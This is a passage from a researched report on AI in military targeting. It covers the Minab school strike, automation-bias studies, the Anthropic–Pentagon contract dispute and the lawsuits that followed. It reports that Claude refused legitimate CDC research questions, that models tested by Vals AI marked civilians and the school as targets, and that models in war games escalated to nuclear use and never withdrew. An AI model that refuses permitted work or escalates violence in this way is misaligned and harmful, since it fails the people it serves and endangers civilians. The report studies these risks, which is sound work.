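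In a non-binding report, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact. It found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Others have blamed Iran for putting a school next to a base, which may have added to the danger but does not explain why a missile hit the school itself.

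Bloomberg's September investigation gives the fullest account of how the mistake happened. Its main sources, unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, describe a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The earliest failure was in record-keeping and did not involve AI. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered that classification into Maven with the other potential targets, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

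Several later checks might have caught the error. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to finalise targets. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. Hegseth had also made cuts of about 90 per cent to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it might not have caught the error.

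Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The staff thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir thought that was the staff's job, and this seems to be a large part of what went wrong.

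### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, and Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg that by September the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

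In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and it has never publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

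Congress has been considering a provision in the House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days might not begin for a long time. The committee could also receive the report without the public seeing it.

### What connects AI to the strike

The best-supported claim is that the school passed through Maven before it became a target. Officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry told Bloomberg this, and it fits Maven's known role in the process. The same officials said that staff relied so heavily on Maven's AI that they failed to notice bad data. The evidence for this is weaker, because it is a judgement about what other people were thinking and nobody has published the interviews behind it.

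The weakest claim is that Claude helped to select the school. The *AI Safety Index* records that its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a "reported link" to the strike. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, traces that link to the Washington Post. According to Anews, the Post's sources described Claude's role in the campaign as a whole. If Claude ranked hundreds of targets for the first day, the school could well have been among them, but nobody has published a log, a prompt or testimony from a named witness to show that it was.

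Removing the AI might not have saved the school. The false classification was already in the database, and a person working through a paper list could have copied it just as easily. Overwhelmed people have made terrible mistakes without such tools, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. But staff with more time or less faith in the software might have looked at a recent satellite image.

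Better software might also have prevented the strike. Palantir later added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

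### Amodei's answer

Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what Claude had done in the strike, but that its use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and thought it showed why that principle matters.

Amodei was probably right that a person gave the order, because many people normally take part in a US strike. But if Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, it could not confirm this from its own records, and Amodei was relying on the Pentagon to have followed the rule.

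The rule also permits a great deal. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the *AI Safety Index*, told Krishan that even if Claude had made a mistake in Minab, "it's not against the red lines". She objects that Anthropic's limits cover types of use, not results. Hamza Chaudhry, also of the Future of Life Institute, warned that targeting could become so fast that the human decision is little more than a "rubber stamp".

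Amodei defended the work more broadly, saying he supports making the US military more effective because he thinks strength deters wars. That is a reason to supply an army with AI, but it doesn't help decide how much the supplier should know about how the army uses it.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a system used in Israel's war in Gaza. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

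The officers said that about one in ten of the people on Lavender's list did not belong there. If their account is correct, that would be some 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed. Republic World misleadingly describes this as a "10% false positive rate". Strictly, a false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly flags. Gaza has roughly a million adults, so a 10 per cent rate would mean close to 100,000 people wrongly flagged, far more than the whole reported list.

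In Ukraine, the AI is often on the drone itself. The pilot chooses a target, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not fully autonomous, because a person selected the target, but nobody may be able to call it off in the last seconds. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer called the danger exposed at Minab familiar in semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is limited, because guidance software can lose a target or follow the wrong one, whereas the missiles at Minab hit the building their planners had chosen.

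### Secrecy, sources and comparisons

The US military keeps secret how many strikes Maven has aided, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such strikes go wrong or compare them with strikes planned by older methods.

The Los Angeles Times, the Hindustan Times and the Straits Times all depend on Bloomberg's reporting for what the Minab investigators found, so there are fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. Anonymity is understandable when people discuss classified work, and Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen other people for background, but readers cannot judge the motives of people they can't identify. An official might prefer to blame software or budget cuts rather than colleagues, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

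Even full access to the records would not establish what would have happened without AI. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced Maven's AI in Somalia in 2017, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. But the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes there in the same year, which could have increased the harm even without Maven.

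The answer also depends on whether one compares the rate of mistaken strikes or their total number. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes, there will be two and a half times as many mistaken strikes.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. Without such checks, he says, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon has carried out a check for Minab but has so far not made the findings public.

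## Experiments on AI advice in military decisions

Company red lines and military doctrine both rely on a person to make the final decision, which helps only if that person can recognise and reject bad advice. A common failure is automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

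Automation bias and algorithm aversion have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, the system that Patriot missile batteries used to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that the operators routinely left the automatic settings on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected its output. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine would therefore not make their decisions safe.

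### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look and answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

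Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was about 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to defer to it. But the researchers did not assign background at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

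Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone that unsure of their own answer has good reason to take advice. The experiment is good evidence about who relies on AI more, but it doesn't establish whose reliance is excessive.

### Cadets and soldiers

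In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

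Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. If a cadet had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI then agreed, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the researchers did not count the wrong final answer as automation bias. Cadets would therefore not necessarily catch the other 92 per cent of a system's errors.

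A similar problem affects the results on algorithm aversion. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so this would mean participants rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figures probably include many trials in which participants kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers.

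The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but background in AI did not significantly predict how often participants followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for cadet status. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had finished its testing and training (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. Timing could also have contributed, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had seen chatbots make things up.

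Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested people already in the military on a more realistic task. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports two experiments using a replica of a decision-support system for targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed this difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying too heavily on one study.

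This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But it compares trust in AI with trust in human analysts, and soldiers may trust both too much. Extra detail also helps only if it is sound. At Minab, more detail from the same outdated database could have made the false classification of the school look better supported.

Participants in both studies also made their decisions individually in a survey, knowing that nobody would die. Armed forces can impose rules that override a person's doubts. If a commander orders staff to approve every recommendation above a certain confidence score, a sceptical reviewer can do little about it. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check names from Lavender were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty commanders had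 chosen to accept.

### When the number of targets grows

Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A made-up example shows why speed matters even if reviewers are fairly good at their job.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of these errors, 20 wrong targets remain. The number of wrong targets remaining is the number of proposals, times the share that are wrong, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. The table shows what happens if the number of proposals doubles over the same period, the catch rate falls to 40 per cent, or both. All the figures are illustrative.

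| Proposed targets | Wrong targets | Share caught | Wrong targets remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 40% | 60 |

When the number of proposals doubles and the catch rate falls, the number of wrong targets that remain triples. To keep that number at 20 with 2,000 proposals, reviewers would have to catch 80 per cent of the errors, with half as much time for each target if staffing stays the same.

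The experiments give some reason to expect that the catch rate falls under pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Time limits were tighter in some rounds, but the pictures also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

More accurate systems can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the example, halving the error rate would leave 25 wrong targets among the original 1,000. If reviewers became so trusting that they caught only 20 per cent of those, 20 would remain, as many as before.

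Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said AI had raised the number of targets it produced from dozens a year to hundreds a week, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية*. Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel calculate that a 300-fold increase in targets would mean 30 times as many wrong identifications, even if AI cut the error rate by 90 per cent.

Shereshevsky is more worried about what happens when the targets are correct. Armies have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they couldn't find them all. A system that finds many more could lead to far greater destruction even if every strike were lawful. Careful reviewers would not prevent this if their only job was to remove mistakes. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is still unclear whether armies in the most bitter wars would cause less destruction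 without such systems.

### Choosing targets from images

NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reports that researchers at Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested how 14 American and Chinese models choose targets. The researchers showed the models simulated drone images of Ukraine, scenes from an imaginary battlefield and real satellite images of Iran. Many of the models marked civilians, ambulances, journalists, or wounded or surrendering soldiers as military targets. Many also kept looking for targets after seeing images of people killed in the imaginary strikes.

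One satellite image showed the school in Minab beside the military site. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 listed the school as a military target in 69 per cent of trials, while three OpenAI models never listed it under ordinary conditions. When the researchers presented the task as a computer game, the OpenAI models listed the school in 28 to 41 per cent of trials and Claude in 72 per cent.

These results suggest that asking a second model to check a target may be a poor safeguard, since Opus 5.5 would usually have confirmed the mistake if an officer had asked it about that image. They are not evidence that Claude chose the school in February, because Opus 5.5 did not exist then. The 69 per cent figure is also not an error rate for ordinary targets, because Vals AI chose a site that had already led to a disastrous mistake.

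Newer models are not necessarily more cautious. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, named at least one target in 6 per cent of trials with satellite images, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. These figures count trials in which a model named any target, whether or not it chose correctly. A military that tested the older model would need to repeat its tests after upgrading.

### Language models in war games

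Researchers have also asked language models to make the decisions of national leaders in simulated crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario, and failed to properly account for differences between opponents. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

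Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, wanted longer games in which a player's reputation could matter. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement.

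Payne measured escalation with a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models were given descriptions of the actions in words, without numbers showing which were more severe. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, so some of the escalation was not chosen by the models.

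The models escalated to nuclear use despite the taboo against it, though they rarely launched a strategic nuclear attack. Threats more often led an opponent to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side's demands or withdraw.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. The results Payne gives for games between different models imply these numbers of wins:

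| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The samples are so small that a split at least as uneven as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would occur about 6 per cent of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Winning also doesn't measure escalation. But Payne describes one model that was apparently passive in open-ended games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat, which fits GPT-5.2's record. That model could have looked safely restrained in a test without deadlines.

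Models can also be too restrained. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative opponent. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even against hostile opponents, which was disastrous for them. Google's Gemini played much more ruthlessly. A general claim that language models are warlike would therefore be too strong.

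It is also unclear how far the war games apply to the models that armed forces use. Payne's models acted as heads of state with no person to overrule them, whereas the US military reportedly uses Claude to help propose and rank targets. A military may also give a model different instructions or classified data, or use a version trained to refuse less. Since a deadline or the word "game" can change the results, any of these differences could too. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

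No model withdrew in Payne's games, which would matter even if a model were only an adviser. Advisers influence decisions partly by choosing which options to present. If a model never suggested backing down, a leader who made every final decision might still not seriously consider doing so.

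## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the June 2026 export order

Researchers can test whether the person approving a strike exercises real judgement only if someone has required that a person approve it. Anthropic insisted on this requirement in its Pentagon contracts, and in the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop it. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models more tightly than the company wanted.

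### The demand for "any lawful use"

The best record of the dispute comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over it. Judge Rita Lin set out a history that the two sides mostly did not contest in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She drew partly on emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

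In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

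Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for Pentagon users already permitted offensive cyber operations, although the company bans ordinary customers from breaking into other people's systems.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit itself. Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" and that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic also built safeguards for the two limits into its models. Training may well make Claude refuse some requests, but Anthropic can't know how often because it can't see them.

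On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

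### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He defended the two limits on different grounds.

His argument about weapons was mainly technical. He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

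He argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and going through millions of them by hand would take too many people. A capable model could automatically assemble them into a detailed picture of every American's life. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the Pentagon could ask Claude to do this as long as no law forbade it.

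Hours before Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, the news site Zeale reported. Michael also argued that the law prohibited it. Amodei's example of surveillance was legal, so Parnell and Michael may have meant something different by the term.

If the Pentagon did not want to do either thing, it could have agreed to the limits and lost little in practice. It objected to letting a supplier set them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, made the same case to the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to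 officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

Michael gave two pieces of evidence for this risk. He testified that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin noted that Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

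The telephone call is the better evidence, because no commander would want to wait for a company in San Francisco to answer the phone during a missile attack. But the call supports choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

### What OpenAI accepted

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and declared that no company working with the military could do commercial business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day and published parts of it on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal.

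The table compares Anthropic's two limits with OpenAI's published terms, including the wording on surveillance that OpenAI added on 2 March.

| Subject | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI accepted | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with listed limits | Existing law |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" | Existing law, the added clauses and OpenAI's filters |
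| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Existing law and policy, and cloud-only deployment |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | None that need a person's approval under the same rules | Existing law and policy |
| Control after delivery | Contract terms only | OpenAI runs and updates its filters, and its cleared staff take part | OpenAI's own safeguards |

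OpenAI added the surveillance wording after a public backlash. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on it but not yet formally signed it. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original text had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. Amodei's complaint was essentially the same. Brown thought the new text dealt with those questions, but also said the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

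The new text covers Amodei's main example, because it prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. It is broader than Anthropic's limit in one way, since it isn't confined to mass surveillance. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may exclude Americans whose data turns up in a search aimed at someone else. A government lawyer could also argue that "consistent with applicable laws" means the clause bans only what is already illegal.

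OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI published do not include this assurance. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go for the government.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff that The Information published. OpenAI has a point about enforcement, because it kept filters running while Anthropic had only a promise. But Anthropic's limits would have applied even to uses that the law or Pentagon policy permitted, and OpenAI's limit on weapons would not. OpenAI's July principles still stated the weapons limit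 without that exception, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer other developers the same terms.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

Amodei said the government had never applied this label to an American company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with suppliers.

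Michael had given the reasons for the decision in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and called the company "a hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic could not have done what the memo described. The company said, in evidence the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills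 Kramer.

OpenAI, by contrast, can update the filters around its models while the military is using them. If the Pentagon's main worry had been a supplier interfering during an operation, OpenAI's agreement should have worried it more. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because it had accepted the lawful-use standard, but in that case the Pentagon's objection would have been to Anthropic's position rather than its technology.

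Removing Claude took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on 1 September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work. When an interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer does not rule out other uses.

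In that interview, Michael gave a broader reason for the designation than the two limits. He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who was in the military's supply chain besides weapons developers. Both bans are in Anthropic's public usage policy, so a defence contractor that buys Claude on ordinary terms would have to follow them, even though Anthropic had offered the Pentagon much looser terms.

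### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar acts by "any person".

Lin heard the case under section 3252 in San Francisco, together with Anthropic's challenge to the orders from Trump and Hegseth. On 26 March she suspended all the challenged measures while the case continued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeals court put the case on hold at both sides' request.

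On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and a complaint in the memo about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also pointed out that agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model while the government called the company a security risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

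The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Trump appointed both judges. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

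On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in an operation and that people might die as a result. Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act requires bad intent, which the majority held it does not.

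| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, 2–1 |
| Why the court thought Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing procedural steps | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless error |
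| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; request for rehearing pending |

The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible, because only one of the laws requires an adversary. Their conclusions about motive are harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging the same officials' conduct over the same few days. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. That is difficult to accept given how much of the memo is about the press. Still, the Pentagon would probably have ended the contract over the refusal alone.

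The majority's evidence about Claude was also thin. Part of it was a case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The case does show that training can make a model refuse legitimate government work, but the same could happen with any supplier's model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

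### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

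In an April brief, technology trade associations including TechNet (2026) argued that the law does not let the government use national security as a pretext in a dispute over commercial terms. Notice & Comment, a legal blog run by the Yale Journal on Regulation, noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute.

The government has had fewer outside supporters in court. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief on the government's side before the panel ruled. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court in November not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right, since companies that sell to the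 government have an interest in limiting this power.

On 18 November the government told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly without a count of the rehearing requests the court turned down. Public reports up to early December show neither a decision nor a settlement.

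For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the 2018 act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the Pentagon could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to set its own limits will have to consider the risk of losing defence contractors as customers, as well as the Pentagon.

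A complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's red lines at the Pentagon either. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her orders never required it to use Claude. Anthropic was defending its right to refuse without further punishment.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence.

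These are the company's own estimates and reports, and Lin's injunction limited the damage from late March onward. Investors were not put off. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon because most of its business came from other customers. A start-up that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in or close.

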